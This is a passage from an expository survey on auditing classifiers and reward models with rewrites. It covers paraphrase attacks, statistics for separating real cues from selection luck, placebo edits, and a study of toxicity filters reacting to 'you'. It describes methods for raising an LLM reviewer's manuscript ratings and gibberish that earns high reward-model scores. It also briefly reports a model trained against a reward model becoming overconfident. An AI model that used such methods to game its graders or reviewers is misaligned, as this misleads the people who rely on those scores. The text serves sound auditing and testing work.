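With reinforcement learning, most of the computation happens up front, in training the paraphraser. The paraphraser rewrites many texts, receives a reward for each, and gradually becomes more likely to produce the kinds of rewrite that received the highest rewards. Both groups added a penalty for drifting too far from the original paraphraser, to keep the text coherent.

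Roth and colleagues trained their paraphrasing model for between 4 and 64 hours on one graphics processor. It then needed 48 classifier queries per text, and on film reviews an average of 19.6 of the 48 rewrites changed the label. The best conventional search they tested changed slightly more labels but needed 976 queries per review. However, the 48 queries exclude those made during training, when the classifier scored at least one paraphrase of each of 2,972 reviews in every pass through the data, for up to 100 passes.

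| Search | Film reviews with a changed label | Classifier queries per review | Rewrites that kept the correct label, according to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling from an ordinary paraphraser (Roth and colleagues) | 30.6% | 48 | all (financial news) |
| Rewrite and rollback (Xu and colleagues) | 63.4% | up to 10,000, plus rollbacks | 85% |
| Trained paraphraser (Roth and colleagues) | 85.5% | 48, plus training | 59% (financial news) |

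The rows don't give a fair ranking, because the two groups used different similarity thresholds and attacked different classifiers. The last column matters most. On financial news, the type of trained paraphraser whose rewrites people checked changed about 80% of the classifier's labels, but only 59% of the sampled rewrites kept the correct label, so the verified rate is roughly 47%. The ordinary paraphraser changed at most 21%, and people rejected none of its rewrites in a small sample. Training therefore found about twice as many real failures, although the unchecked rates differ by a factor of about four.

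Kassem and Saad compared targeted and untargeted paraphrasing more directly. Five classifiers correctly labelled 63% to 90% of untargeted paraphrases, but only 35% to 42% of targeted ones. The two sets did not cover the same texts, because the untargeted paraphraser failed the meaning filter on three of the five datasets. Human reviewers checked 36 targeted rewrites of film reviews and judged 72% valid. One published rewrite nearly reverses the original meaning, changing praise for a film as proof "that a fresh take is always possible" to proof "that you dont need to reinvent the wheel".

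A trained rewriter favours cues that work on many texts, since those earn the most reward, and it may never learn a cue that matters in only a few. It also can't find cues that are missing from its training data. Kassem and Saad removed punctuation and capitals from all their texts, so their paraphraser could not have shown that a classifier relied on exclamation marks.

### Language models that see earlier scores

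These systems predate large language models that could do the same work from a prompt. Kaneko (2026), in *Paraphrasing Adversarial Attack on LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, used no training. The target was a language model that rates scientific manuscripts, and the rewriter paraphrased only the abstract. In each of 32 rounds, the rewriter was given the previous round's paraphrases with their scores and wrote eight more. Kaneko discarded paraphrases that were too dissimilar to the original or had more than 1.2 times its perplexity. Because the ratings varied from run to run, Kaneko averaged eight ratings for each paraphrase, which took 2,048 queries per manuscript.

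On one conference's scale of 1 to 6, the search with the strongest rewriter raised the manuscripts' average rating from 2.3 to at least 4.5. The same number of ordinary paraphrases raised it only to 2.5, so nearly all of the gain came from the feedback. Three annotators rated the guided paraphrases about as close in meaning to the originals as the ordinary ones. A method designed for attacking language models, which didn't require rewrites to preserve meaning, scored far worse on closeness of meaning.

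This approach can change tone, order and emphasis in one step, which three-word edits can't. But it alters many features at once, so the auditor has to work out afterwards which of them mattered. *RewardExplainer* (2026) identifies candidate features before rewriting, for reward models, which score a language model's answers for quality. A model first describes what seems to drive the score. The researchers discard the features that reflect real quality, and a rewriter adds one of the rest to a poorer answer while trying to preserve its content. The two versions differ in fewer features than with free rewriting, but the method can only test features that the model described.

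### How a search finds gains without a cue

Every method so far keeps the rewrites with the best scores, so some gain is certain even if the classifier has no shortcut. Suppose the scores of a text's rewrites scatter around the original score with a standard deviation of $\sigma$, and no cue is at work. If the scatter is normal and the rewrites are independent, the best of $k$ gains on average

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{gain}] = \sigma\, m_k ,$$

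where $m_k$ is the expected largest value among $k$ draws from a standard normal distribution. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) derives the same expression for how much the winner of an auction overestimates an item's value. For seven rewrites, $m_7$ is about 1.35, so with $\sigma = 0.05$ the best one gains 0.07.

The effect on labels is larger. The last column below shows the chance that at least one rewrite of a text scoring 0.55 falls below a threshold of 0.5.

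| Rewrites | Average gain of the best | Chance of a label change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 16% |
| 4 | 0.05 | 50% |
| 7 | 0.07 | 70% |
| 16 | 0.09 | 94% |
| 48 | 0.11 | over 99% |

An auditor could report a 70% label flip rate for texts near the threshold without having found anything systematic. The flips show that the classifier is unstable there, but not that the changes share a cue.

The right remedy depends on where the scatter comes from. A language model asked for a rating may give the same text 3 one time and 4 the next. For scores that vary like this, Shah and Li (2026) prove in *Holdout Best-of-N* that one fresh score for the winner is an unbiased estimate of its true average, provided the fresh score wasn't used to choose it. But most classifiers give the same text the same score every time, so scoring the winner again changes nothing. The scatter in their scores comes from the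 many small differences between rewrites.

### Undirected rewrites and fresh texts

The undirected run in the pseudocode measures how much selection contributes to the gain. It uses the same rewriter, number of candidates and rule for keeping the best as the directed run. If the best directed rewrite gains 0.18 on average and the best undirected one gains 0.07, only the difference of 0.11 needs explaining. The two runs should also make changes of about the same size. If directed rewrites change more words and their score changes have a standard deviation of 0.08, the best of seven gains 0.11 on average by chance alone. That is 0.04 more than the undirected gain, and the auditor would attribute the excess to a cue that doesn't exist. Once the auditor suspects a particular cue, placebo edits that leave it in place give a stricter comparison.

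The auditor can also confirm the finding on texts that the search never used. To do this, the auditor turns the finding into a rule, such as replacing "plot" with "story", applies it once to each new text, and averages the changes in score. Because the auditor doesn't pick the best of several rewrites, random changes in score tend to cancel out. With the same scatter of 0.05 and 200 new reviews, the standard error is about 0.0035, so an average change of 0.02 would be easy to distinguish from chance.

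In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) measured how much a score is inflated when it comes from the same items used for selection. A language model repeatedly rewrote its own instructions and kept a new version if it scored better on a small test set. With 16 test items, the final score was 13 to 20 percentage points higher than the accuracy on 600 items the loop had never used. With 256 items, the excess was 1 to 5 points. A search also selects a rule for rewriting reviews on a limited set of texts, so the rule's measured effect is probably inflated too. Hu and Tang found that testing on 64 fresh items removes the average bias, but a single estimate is still off by about 6 points, so a small set of fresh texts can only confirm large effects.

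Kaneko's results include a partial check of this kind. The model that guided the search rated the manuscripts 2.7 on average before the search and between 4.2 and 4.5 afterwards. Other models that played no part in the search rated the same rewrites 3.2 to 3.8. Lucky ratings during the search can't explain the gain that remains with these other models. The rest of the gain may be luck, or it may come from cues that only the first model responds to.

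### Signs of a bad search

If all the successful rewrites sound alike, the search may have found the rewriter's style rather than a cue in the original texts. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, had models paraphrase their own output fifteen times in a row and found that the text soon alternated between two similar forms. Varying the prompt or switching between four different models did not break the pattern. More rounds don't guarantee more variety, so it helps to restart some branches from the original text. Trained rewriters have the same problem. The one in *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) settled on a narrow set of framings, and word-level remedies did not restore variety.

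Repeating the search with a second rewriter from another developer is a good test. If the score changes only with the first rewriter, that rewriter's style is the likely explanation. The auditor should avoid using the same model as both rewriter and classifier, because Kaneko found that models tended to give larger gains to paraphrases they had written themselves.

Odd text is another warning. If the best rewrites get steadily stranger from round to round, $\lambda$ is too low. During training, Roth and colleagues' paraphraser learned to add phone numbers, pad sentences with "and and and", and cut a review off before its verdict. They had to add two more constraints to stop very short sentences and tacked-on words such as "nonetheless". In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) removed the requirement for readable language. The leading reward model they tested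 gave the resulting nonsense average scores of 33.6 and 43.8 in two versions of the experiment, compared with 17.5 for answers by GPT-5. Random strings scored −3.4, so the search had found patterns that the model specifically rewards. That is a serious fault in a reward model, but it is little evidence of which cues matter in ordinary writing.

A strong cue can hide weaker ones, and this is the hardest failure to notice. Suppose changing the word "plot" shifts a review classifier's score by 0.14, and changing the exclamation marks shifts it by 0.08. A search that keeps only the best rewrite will nearly always keep one that changed "plot", and the exclamation marks will look irrelevant. The log still contains the rewrites that changed only the punctuation, so it can show the smaller effect.

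### When to stop

Many programs stop as soon as the label changes. R&R runs 50 copies of a text at once and stops when half of them have a wrong label. Stopping early saves queries but favours whichever cue changes the label fastest. For an audit, it is better to fix the number of rounds and rewrites in advance and use all of them on every text, including those whose label changed early. A fixed number also makes label flip rates comparable between texts and between classifiers.

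After confirming a cue, the auditor can repeat the search while rejecting any rewrite that changes it, which can reveal weaker cues. If the directed run no longer gains more than the undirected one on fresh texts, further searching with that rewriter is unlikely to find much. A different rewriter may still find something, especially if the first one never changed punctuation or layout.

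## From a pile of rewrites to a named cue

A search produces a log of rewrites and scores, but a successful rewrite usually changes several things at once, so it doesn't show which change lowered the score. Suppose the library's classifier gives "You have charged me twice for one book!" a score of 0.70 and "My account shows two charges for one book." a score of 0.22. The rewrite dropped "you", removed the exclamation mark and made the account the subject of the sentence, and any of these changes could have lowered the score.

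More searching doesn't solve this problem. *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025) uses a reward model's own scores to steer a language model towards answers that the reward model misjudges. This requires no list of suspected features, but someone would still have to work out what the misjudged answers have in common.

The auditor compares the logged rewrites that changed the classifier's score with those that didn't, and proposes cues that might explain the difference. To test these cues, the auditor edits one at a time, subtracts the effect of a placebo edit, and repeats the measurement on new texts.

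### Comparing rewrites that moved the score with rewrites that didn't

Suppose the log contains 400 rewrites that passed the meaning check, and the score fell by at least 0.1 in 100 of them. These counts are invented:

| Change | Rewrites | Score fell |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped "you" and an exclamation mark | 40 | 34 (85%) |
| Dropped only "you" | 20 | 14 (70%) |
| Dropped only an exclamation mark | 50 | 11 (22%) |
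| Dropped neither | 290 | 41 (14%) |

The score fell in half of the 90 rewrites that dropped an exclamation mark, but most of those 45 rewrites also dropped "you". Dropping the exclamation mark alone makes little difference, so "you" is more likely to be the cue.

The undirected run is the best source for these counts, because a rewriter that sees earlier scores also copies irrelevant changes from the successful rewrites. Even undirected counts only suggest a cue, because the 20 rewrites that dropped only "you" may share some other change that nobody counted.

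### Replacement rules

Ribeiro and colleagues built their replacement rules from paraphrases that changed a label. For each paraphrase, their program found the shortest stretch of words that differed from the original. For example, if "What color is it?" became "Which color is it?", it generated a candidate rule that replaced "What" with "Which". It also generated narrower rules that included a neighbouring word, and rules that used a part of speech, such as "What NOUN" to "Which NOUN".

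The program then chose a small set of rules by three criteria. The first was semantic equivalence: a rule had to preserve the meaning at least 90% of the time. "What" to "Which" failed because it also produces "Which is he doing?". To measure similarity, they used a translation model's probability $P(x' \mid x)$ of producing $x'$ as a paraphrase of $x$:

$$S(x,x') = \min\left(1,\ \frac{P(x' \mid x)}{P(x \mid x)}\right).$$

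The other criteria were that the rules should cause many errors and shouldn't duplicate each other. Let $A(x,r)$ be 1 if rule $r$ changes the label of $x$ and keeps its meaning, and 0 otherwise. The program looked for the set $R$, up to a fixed size, with the highest value of

$$\sum_{x} \max_{r \in R}\ S(x, r(x))\, A(x,r).$$

Because of the maximum, each text counts only once however many rules break it, so a rule that breaks the same texts as another adds almost nothing. Finding the best set exactly is impractical, so the program kept adding the rule with the largest gain, which guarantees at least 63% of the best possible value.

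Ribeiro and colleagues compared these rules with rules written by 26 people trained in machine learning or language processing. The experts' rules overturned 3.3% of a sentiment classifier's correct predictions. The program's rules, counting only those the experts accepted as preserving meaning, overturned 10.9%. For a system that answers questions about images, the figures were 3.0% and 14.2%. Human review was still necessary because the experts accepted only about 17 of the program's 20 sentiment rules and fewer than 9 of its 20 rules for image questions, which included replacing "on" with "in".

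Two opposite replacement rules are more informative than one. In the published examples, replacing "movie" with "film" turned negative labels positive, and the reverse replacement turned positive labels negative. This suggests that the classifier treats "film" as the more favourable word. If a rule works in only one direction, the classifier could just be generally unstable. Replacement rules can't describe a cue like formality, though, because it has no fixed wording.

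### Patterns in the grammar

Some cues are easier to recognise as types of phrase. Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2022), in *Finding Dataset Shortcuts with Grammar Induction*, looked for them in labelled training data. They had a program learn a grammar from the texts, meaning a set of rules that build sentences out of nested phrases, each with a probability. The program then found the most probable structure of every text. Each phrase in these structures became a yes-or-no feature $Z$, and they ranked the features by their mutual information with the label $Y$:

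$$I(Z;Y) = \sum_{z,\,y} p(z,y) \log \frac{p(z,y)}{p(z)\,p(y)}.$$

This is 0 if the phrase carries no information about the label. It is highest for phrases that are both common and strongly associated with one label.

The grammar groups phrases that play similar roles, so it can find cues that a list of words would split up. In film reviews, it put "4/10", "my grade: f" and "1/2 from ****" in one group. Another group contained durations such as "90 minutes", and negative reviews were almost three times as likely as positive ones to mention a film's length. For natural language inference, Friedman and colleagues used a grammar that analyses both sentences together. It found 1,235 pairs in which the subject changes to an opposite, such as "man" to "woman", and 91% of them were labelled "contradiction".

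These are shortcuts in the data, so the researchers also tested whether BERT used them. One edit added an opposite adjective to an unrelated noun. For example, a white ball in the second sentence doesn't contradict two black dogs in the first. For 71% of the examples BERT had originally labelled correctly, it wrongly predicted "contradiction" on at least one edited version. The researchers didn't compare this with adding an unrelated adjective, so some of the errors may come from adding any word at all.

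An auditor could apply the same method to the log, with "the score fell" in place of the class label. An original and its rewrite are a pair of sentences, so a grammar for pairs could capture structural changes that replacement rules miss. The main obstacle is that computation grows with the cube of each sentence's length. Friedman and colleagues used only pairs whose lengths multiplied to less than 225, or about 15 words each.

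### Explanations that a model proposes

In *RewardExplainer*, a language model describes what seems to drive a reward model's scores. To test each description, a rewriter adds the suggested feature to the lower-scored of two answers to the same question and removes it from the higher-scored one. The description passes if adding the feature raises the score and removing it lowers the score.

Across three reward models, only 35% to 38% of GPT-4o's suggested explanations passed in both directions. The researchers then trained smaller models to prefer explanations that had passed, which raised the share to between 38% and 48%. Because most explanations failed, an auditor should treat even a plausible one as a guess until an edit confirms it.

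Passing both tests is not conclusive either. In one example, the question was how many legs a MacBook has, and the lower-scored answer was four. Adding the feature "clarifies the context" to this answer raised its score by 5.56, while removing it from the better answer lowered that score by only 0.33. Clarifying the wrong answer may well have also corrected it, and that unintended change would have a large effect on the score. The pass rule depends only on the direction of each score change, not on how its size compares with the effect of an unrelated edit.

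### Editing one cue and subtracting a placebo

A single-cue edit changes the suspected cue and as little else as possible. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) argue that even a careful edit is a "compound treatment", because it combines the intended change with incidental changes in wording. A language model changed its answers to 14.9% of 919 medical questions when they swapped the patient's gender, and to 14.1% when they paraphrased one sentence and left the gender alone. The first figure by itself is therefore not enough to show gender bias.

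A placebo's effect depends on how much text it changes. When Yang and colleagues paraphrased 5% of a medical text's tokens (words or parts of words), a model changed 6% of its answers to one question. When they paraphrased 60%, it changed 14%. A placebo that changes too little text therefore makes the cue look more important than it is, and one that changes too much can hide a real effect. For their main comparison, Yang and colleagues aimed to match the share of changed tokens to within half a percentage point.

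They then repeated an earlier study that had found language models sensitive to patients' gender and writing style. Only 5 of 120 tests showed a significantly larger effect than the placebo, and all 5 involved colourful language and the smaller of two models. Asking the model the same question several times did not adequately replace the placebo. Of 24 combinations of edit, question and model, 14 had effects larger than the random variation between runs, but in 12 of those the effect was not significantly larger than that of a paraphrase.

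To check that the method could detect a real effect, Yang and colleagues asked "Is this patient male?" and swapped the patient's gender. The smaller model changed 87% of its answers, 84 percentage points more than after the placebo. They also raised the patient's age by one year, which should not affect the answer, and found no significant effect on four of five measures and a marginal one on the fifth. An auditor can run similar checks on the library's classifier. Adding an insult should raise the score a lot, and changing the book's title should barely change it.

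A cue may have an effect even if its result is no larger than the placebo's. The medical tests used only 100 texts, and a paraphrase that slightly alters the meaning makes the placebo effect too large. With 4,472 biographies, Yang and colleagues detected a small effect of gender on whether a model identified someone as a professor or a nurse. The gender cue changed the label only 0.7 percentage points more often than the placebo did, but its effect was clear in the underlying scores. Scores are more sensitive than labels because a score can fall from 0.95 to 0.85 without changing the label.

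A placebo can change many labels even if its average effect on the score is zero, as when it raises half the scores by 0.1 and lowers the other half by 0.1. An auditor who reports label flip rates should therefore subtract the placebo's flip rate separately.

### Rewriting twice

Designing a placebo is difficult for an attribute like length or sentiment, because the rewriter has to change much of the text. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *RATE*, avoid the problem by rewriting each text twice. Let $R$ be a reward model's score and $\mathrm{Re}(y,w)$ a rewrite of text $y$ that has the attribute if $w=1$ and lacks it if $w=0$. For a text that starts with the attribute, the rewriter removes it and then puts it back, and the estimated effect is

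$$\delta = R\bigl(\mathrm{Re}(\mathrm{Re}(y,0),1)\bigr) - R\bigl(\mathrm{Re}(y,0)\bigr).$$

For a text that starts without it, the rewriter adds the attribute and then removes it:

$$\delta = R\bigl(\mathrm{Re}(y,1)\bigr) - R\bigl(\mathrm{Re}(\mathrm{Re}(y,1),0)\bigr).$$

RATE averages $\delta$ over all the texts. Neither formula uses the original's score, so both sides of the comparison include the rewriter's side effects.

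One test of RATE measured the effect of starting a film review with a vowel, which a reward model should ignore. Typos were added to the reviews that started with a vowel. One such review began "It wsa great to see smoe of" and scored −7.6. The rewriter made it start with "Great" and also corrected the typos without being asked, and the score rose to −5.6. When the rewriter put "It" back, the typos stayed corrected and the score didn't change. Comparing the original with the first rewrite gives an effect of −2.0 for starting with a vowel. RATE compares the two rewrites instead and gives 0.

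Reber and colleagues prove that RATE is correct on average under two assumptions. One is that the side effects follow the same distribution whether the rewriter adds the attribute or removes it. The other is that the score is a sum,

$$R = R_{W,Z} + R_{\xi},$$

where $R_{W,Z}$ depends on the attribute $W$ and on the features $Z$ that the rewriter never changes, and $R_{\xi}$ depends on the features $\xi$ that it may change. For a text that starts with the attribute, let $\xi'$ be those features after the first rewrite and $\xi''$ after the second. Then

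$$\mathbb{E}[\delta] = R_{W,Z}(1,Z) - R_{W,Z}(0,Z) + \mathbb{E}[R_\xi(\xi'')] - \mathbb{E}[R_\xi(\xi')].$$

The last two terms cancel because $\xi'$ and $\xi''$ have the same distribution, which leaves only the effect of the attribute.

As the researchers added more typos to the reviews that started with a vowel, RATE's estimate stayed near zero, while the single-rewrite estimate moved further from it. In a second test, they made the positive reviews longer and measured the effect of length on a sentiment classifier. RATE's estimate again stayed near zero, and the single-rewrite estimate had only a small error. Comparing the average scores of long and short reviews gave a large false effect.

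On real reward models, RATE found much smaller effects of length than this simple comparison did, so some reported length bias may come from the evaluation data. Rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice cost only about $60. But the method needs an attribute that makes sense for every text. For example, a neutral question about folding clothes ended up asking about clothes that were "frustratingly square" after the rewriter had to change its sentiment and then change it back.

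### Three estimates of one effect

Suppose the auditor suspects that the classifier responds to the word "you". The auditor takes 200 polite complaints that contain the word and weren't used in the search, and the rewriter produces three new versions of each. The examples and mean scores are invented.

| Version | Example | Mean score |
|---|---|---|
| Original | You have charged me twice for one book! | 0.62 |
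| "You" removed | My account shows two charges for one book. | 0.41 |
| Placebo edit | You have billed me twice for a single book. | 0.57 |
| "You" put back | You have put two charges on my account for one book. | 0.55 |

The naive effect compares the original with the version without "you":

$$0.62 - 0.41 = 0.21.$$

The placebo-corrected effect subtracts the change that the placebo edit caused:

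$$(0.62 - 0.41) - (0.62 - 0.57) = 0.16.$$

The double-rewrite effect compares the version with "you" put back with the version without it:

$$0.55 - 0.41 = 0.14.$$

Let $c$ be the effect of "you" itself, and let $a$ be the fall in score from side effects of removing it, such as losing the exclamation mark. The total fall is $c + a = 0.21$. The three methods differ only in their value for $a$. The naive estimate sets $a$ to 0. The placebo correction uses the fall after the placebo edit, 0.05, and the double rewrite uses the fall between the original and the version with "you" put back, 0.07.

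The better estimate is the one whose side effects are most like those of the removal. The placebo edit goes through the rewriter once, as the removal does, but in this example it only swaps words, while the removal reorganises the sentence. Putting "you" back keeps the reorganised sentence but takes a second pass through the rewriter. If that second pass lowers the score further, or "you" returns in a less prominent position, 0.14 is too low. The auditor can check for this by also giving the version without "you" a placebo edit, so that both versions have been rewritten twice.

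The choice hardly matters here. If the differences between paired scores have a standard deviation of 0.15, each estimate has a margin of error of about 0.02. The auditor can report an effect of 0.14 to 0.16 and attribute between a quarter and a third of the naive figure to side effects.

### Backup cues and interactions

Editing one cue at a time can fail when the classifier uses several. The invented scores below show two ways "you" and an exclamation mark might combine.

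| | Neither cue | Only "you" | Only "!" | Both cues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backup cues | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| Joint cues | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.62 |

With backup cues, removing "you" from a text that also has an exclamation mark lowers the score by only 0.02, because the exclamation mark alone keeps it high. The auditor might conclude that neither cue matters, although removing both lowers the score by 0.42. With joint cues, removing either one lowers the score by about 0.4, but adding just one to a text that has neither barely changes the score. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021) planted joint cues, in which a word determined the label only if another particular word was also present, and notes that they are trivial for a deep model to learn but can be much harder for a person to spot.

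The auditor can measure the interaction by scoring all four versions:

$$s_{\text{both}} - s_{\text{you}} - s_{!} + s_{\text{neither}}.$$

This is 0 if the two effects simply add up. It is −0.38 for the backup cues and 0.39 for the joint cues. Testing every combination of ten cues would take 1,024 versions of each text, but there are only 45 pairs, so testing pairs is usually manageable.

The corrections for side effects can also fail when cues act jointly. If the rewriter always dropped exclamation marks, the placebo correction and the double rewrite would both compare "only you" with "neither cue" and give an effect of 0.02. But deleting "you" by hand and leaving the exclamation mark would lower the score by 0.41. RATE's second assumption is that this doesn't happen, so a few texts are worth editing by hand to see whether the results agree.

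Some evidence suggests that backup cues are common. *MiMu* (2025) cites earlier work on images which found that shortcuts "come in multiples" and that reducing reliance on one can increase reliance on others. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) found something similar in a language model trained to get high scores from a reward model. Adding a length penalty made the model's answers shorter but also more overconfident, and its accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell. Neither problem appeared without the penalty, and measuring only answer length would have missed both.

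### Cues that suffice and cues the classifier needs

With a threshold of 0.5, either backup cue above is enough to produce the label, so removing one doesn't change the label if the other remains. The joint cues produce the label only when both are present, so removing either one changes it. Adding a cue and removing it can therefore give different results even when both tests are correct, and the auditor should report them separately. Reber and colleagues do this by calculating one average for texts that start with the attribute and another for texts that start without it.

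Sufficiency can vary a lot between similar words. Balkır and colleagues found that the word "Muslims" was highly sufficient for a flag in five of six classifiers of hate speech or abuse, while "women" was much less so. An auditor who tested only "women" would have understated the problem.

A classifier can be right to depend on a cue. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) defines a feature's probability of necessity as the chance that changing the feature changes the correct label, and its probability of sufficiency as the chance that adding the feature produces that label. In film reviews, a director's name scores low on both, so a sentiment classifier should ignore it. The word "not" often has high necessity and low sufficiency, so a good classifier has to respond to it but shouldn't treat every text containing it as negative.

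Testing for that fault requires keeping "not" and changing the words around it, which introduces new features. Joshi and colleagues show how much this matters for a different cue, the number of words two sentences share. They looked at sentence pairs that share most of their words but in which the first sentence doesn't imply the second. BERT labelled 82.5% of these pairs correctly in ordinary test data, but only 12.9% in a test set by McCoy and colleagues, which contains constructions that are rare in the training data. BERT's low accuracy there may be partly due to those constructions, and not just to reliance on shared words.

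### Testing many cues at once

An auditor who tests 40 irrelevant cues at the usual 5% significance level should expect two false findings, and has an 87% chance of at least one if the tests are independent. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests, so each of the 40 cues would need a p-value below 0.00125.

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, applied this to language models making decisions about job applicants, loans and university admissions. A model proposed cues after reading only 30 cases per task, and the researchers tested them on 766 to 2,500. For each cue, a rewriter produced one version that emphasised the cue and another that removed it, and a language model discarded cues whose edits changed other things too. The researchers saved about a third of the computation by stopping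 tests early when a result was already clear or a cue had little chance of reaching significance.

They compared the two versions with McNemar's test, which uses only the pairs with different decisions. If the cue has no effect, these pairs should split about evenly between the two directions. The library's auditor could use the same test to compare the placebo version of each complaint with the version without "you". Suppose 31 complaints get a flag only in the placebo version and 9 only in the version without "you". The test statistic is

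$$\frac{(31-9)^2}{31+9} = 12.1,$$

which gives a p-value of about 0.0005. This is below 0.00125, so the finding would survive the correction for 40 cues.

Arcuschin and colleagues also found that one cue can require several tests. Their hiring results include six versions of the gender test, which swapped pronouns, changed first names or added explicit markers such as "male Director", and the same model sometimes gave different results on different versions. The library's auditor can similarly replace "you" with "the library" or rewrite the sentence around "my account", which changes it much more. If only the larger change lowers the score, the cue is probably the sentence's structure and not the pronoun.

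## What rewriting shows about toxicity filters

The fictional library classifier in the earlier examples flags polite complaints because they contain "you". Yue and Vance (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, found the same fault in large language models that label online comments. Researchers had already found that toxicity filters respond to several other surface cues.

### Cues known from earlier work

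Swearing is the most obvious feature that toxicity filters respond to. Detoxify, a widely used open-source toxicity classifier, comes with a warning that it scores profanity as toxic "regardless of the tone or the intent of the author", according to *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau et al., 2026), a review of 241 papers that use or study Perspective API.

Toxicity filters also respond to the names of social groups. When Jigsaw, the Google subsidiary behind Perspective, tested an early version, the sentence "I am a gay man" scored as toxic. Hateful comments often name the groups they attack, so the names appear in training comments labeled toxic. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) sent about five million queries to five commercial moderation services and found that they often relied on group names such as "black". In one test, Google's service flagged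 385 of 400 texts about Jewish people, although only 200 were toxic.

Perspective also flags African-American English disproportionately. Jigsaw never documented who labelled its training data or what instructions they had, so outsiders can measure this disparity but can't trace its source. Comments in different dialects may differ in subject or in how often they contain swearing, so rewriting the same comments from one dialect into another would better test the effect of dialect itself.

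### Negation and Perspective API

Negation exposes the opposite fault, overstability, where the meaning changes but the score barely does. In *Not-in-Perspective*, Alexiou and Mertoguno (2026) expanded a test that Hosseini and colleagues had run on Perspective in 2017. They took 800 comments from Jigsaw's public data, identified the most toxic words using a profanity filter and Perspective's scores, and put "not" in front of each word. Perspective scored only 0.3% of the altered comments below 0.5, the threshold for toxicity. In one of the 2017 examples, changing "you are an idiot" to "you are not an idiot" lowered the score from 0.95 to 0.80.

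The 0.3% figure probably exaggerates the fault. Alexiou and Mertoguno counted every negated comment as non-toxic without having anyone read it, and some still contained other insults. The same problem affects the test of their proposed repair, which scores negated phrases separately and reverses their scores. The repair raised the share of comments below the threshold to between 82% and 87%, but a filter that never flagged anything would have reached 100%.

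The result may also describe an old version of Perspective, since the paper cites web pages last accessed in April 2022. Jigsaw retrained the model without announcing every update. When other researchers rescored a set of prompts with a later version, the number labelled toxic fell by 49%, according to the review by Hartmann and colleagues.

Perspective will shut down after December 31, 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. The review's archive holds Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts, but it can't score new rewrites, so nobody will be able to run further tests like these on Perspective.

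### Second-person address in news comments

Yue and Vance expect language models to replace Perspective in research on online conversations, so they tested how well these models detect toxicity. Their main dataset contains 1.25 million comments on news articles, each labeled by crowd raters, usually four. A comment counts as toxic if at least half of its raters called it toxic or very toxic, and 7.6% of the comments met that threshold.

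The researchers gave the raters' question to Claude Haiku 5.5, a language model from Anthropic, and it flagged 22% of the comments. They then counted the second-person words ("you", "your", "yourself" and so on) in only the comments that the crowd considered non-toxic. For a human comparison, they picked one rater at random for each comment and compared that rater's answer with the majority answer of the others. They also tested Detoxify and a second Anthropic model, Claude Sonnet 5.5.

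| Labeller | False positives without "you" | False positives with four or more |
|---|---|---|
| One human rater | 5.9% | 10.0% |
| Detoxify | 2.6% | 8.4% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 12.1% | 50.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 16.5% | 51.5% |

Longer comments contain more second-person words, but the pattern also held among comments of similar length. Haiku flagged one harmless comment that began "I recommend you also read this awesome article", but classified it as non-toxic when "they" replaced "you".

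This fault can mislead researchers who study whether online discussions become more hostile as they go on. Replies tend to address the person they answer. Among non-toxic comments, 23% of those that open a thread contain a second-person word, compared with 61% of those six or more replies down. Toxicity falls by 0.12 percentage points with each level of reply according to the crowd's labels, but rises by 0.93 points according to Haiku's. Yue and Vance call this 1.05-point difference a false rise.

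The false rise disappeared when they compared only comments with the same number of second-person words. But that comparison also controls for anything that usually accompanies "you", such as a question or a disagreement, so they then edited the word itself.

### Three ways to edit the pronoun

Yue and Vance already suspected a particular cue, so they made edits to test it instead of searching for rewrites that moved the score. They made most of these edits to comments that fewer than 20% of raters had called toxic.

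The pronoun-only edit is a fixed rule that replaces "you" with "they" or "them", "your" with "their", and so on, and changes almost nothing else. The rule is crude and sometimes produces sentences like "I bet them're wrong". Haiku labelled the originals and the edited versions in one shuffled batch, so a difference between batches couldn't explain the result.

Paraphrasing avoids the clumsy grammar. Sonnet rewrote each comment twice, from two prompts that differed in one sentence. Its instructions both times were to change the words but keep exactly the same meaning, tone and level of politeness. The sentence that differed was an instruction either to keep addressing the person as "you" or to refer to that person in the third person. The version that keeps "you" is the placebo edit.

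The reverse edit starts from other comments, which contain "they" but no "you", and changes "they" to "you".

The table shows Haiku's flag rate for replies at least two levels down. The last column is that rate minus Haiku's flag rate for thread-opening comments.

| Edit | Deep replies flagged | Gap between deep replies and opening comments |
|---|---|---|
| Pronoun only, "you" to "they" | 28.4% → 19.5% | 5.7 → −0.4 points |
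| Paraphrase with "you" → paraphrase in the third person | 26.7% → 18.1% | 6.4 → 1.2 points |
| Reverse, "they" to "you" | 9.8% → 14.6% | −7.2 → −7.5 points |

Haiku flagged 28.4% of the original deep replies and 26.7% of the paraphrases that kept "you", so rewording alone made little difference. Paraphrasing in the third person lowered the rate by almost nine more percentage points. Sonnet's labels changed in the same direction, but they are less independent evidence than Haiku's because Sonnet wrote the paraphrases.

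Yue and Vance applied the pronoun-only edit to all 24,116 second-person comments in a sample of about 60,000. Haiku's false rise fell by 67%, from 1.23 to 0.40 points per level, and Sonnet's fell by 73%. When they compared only comments within the same thread, the edit removed Haiku's false rise completely, so the remainder must come from differences between threads.

The paraphrases closed about four fifths of the gap in flag rates between deep replies and opening comments. The researchers didn't calculate this share for the other two edits. The reverse edit, which added "you", raised the flag rate by about five points at both depths, so it left the gap almost unchanged.

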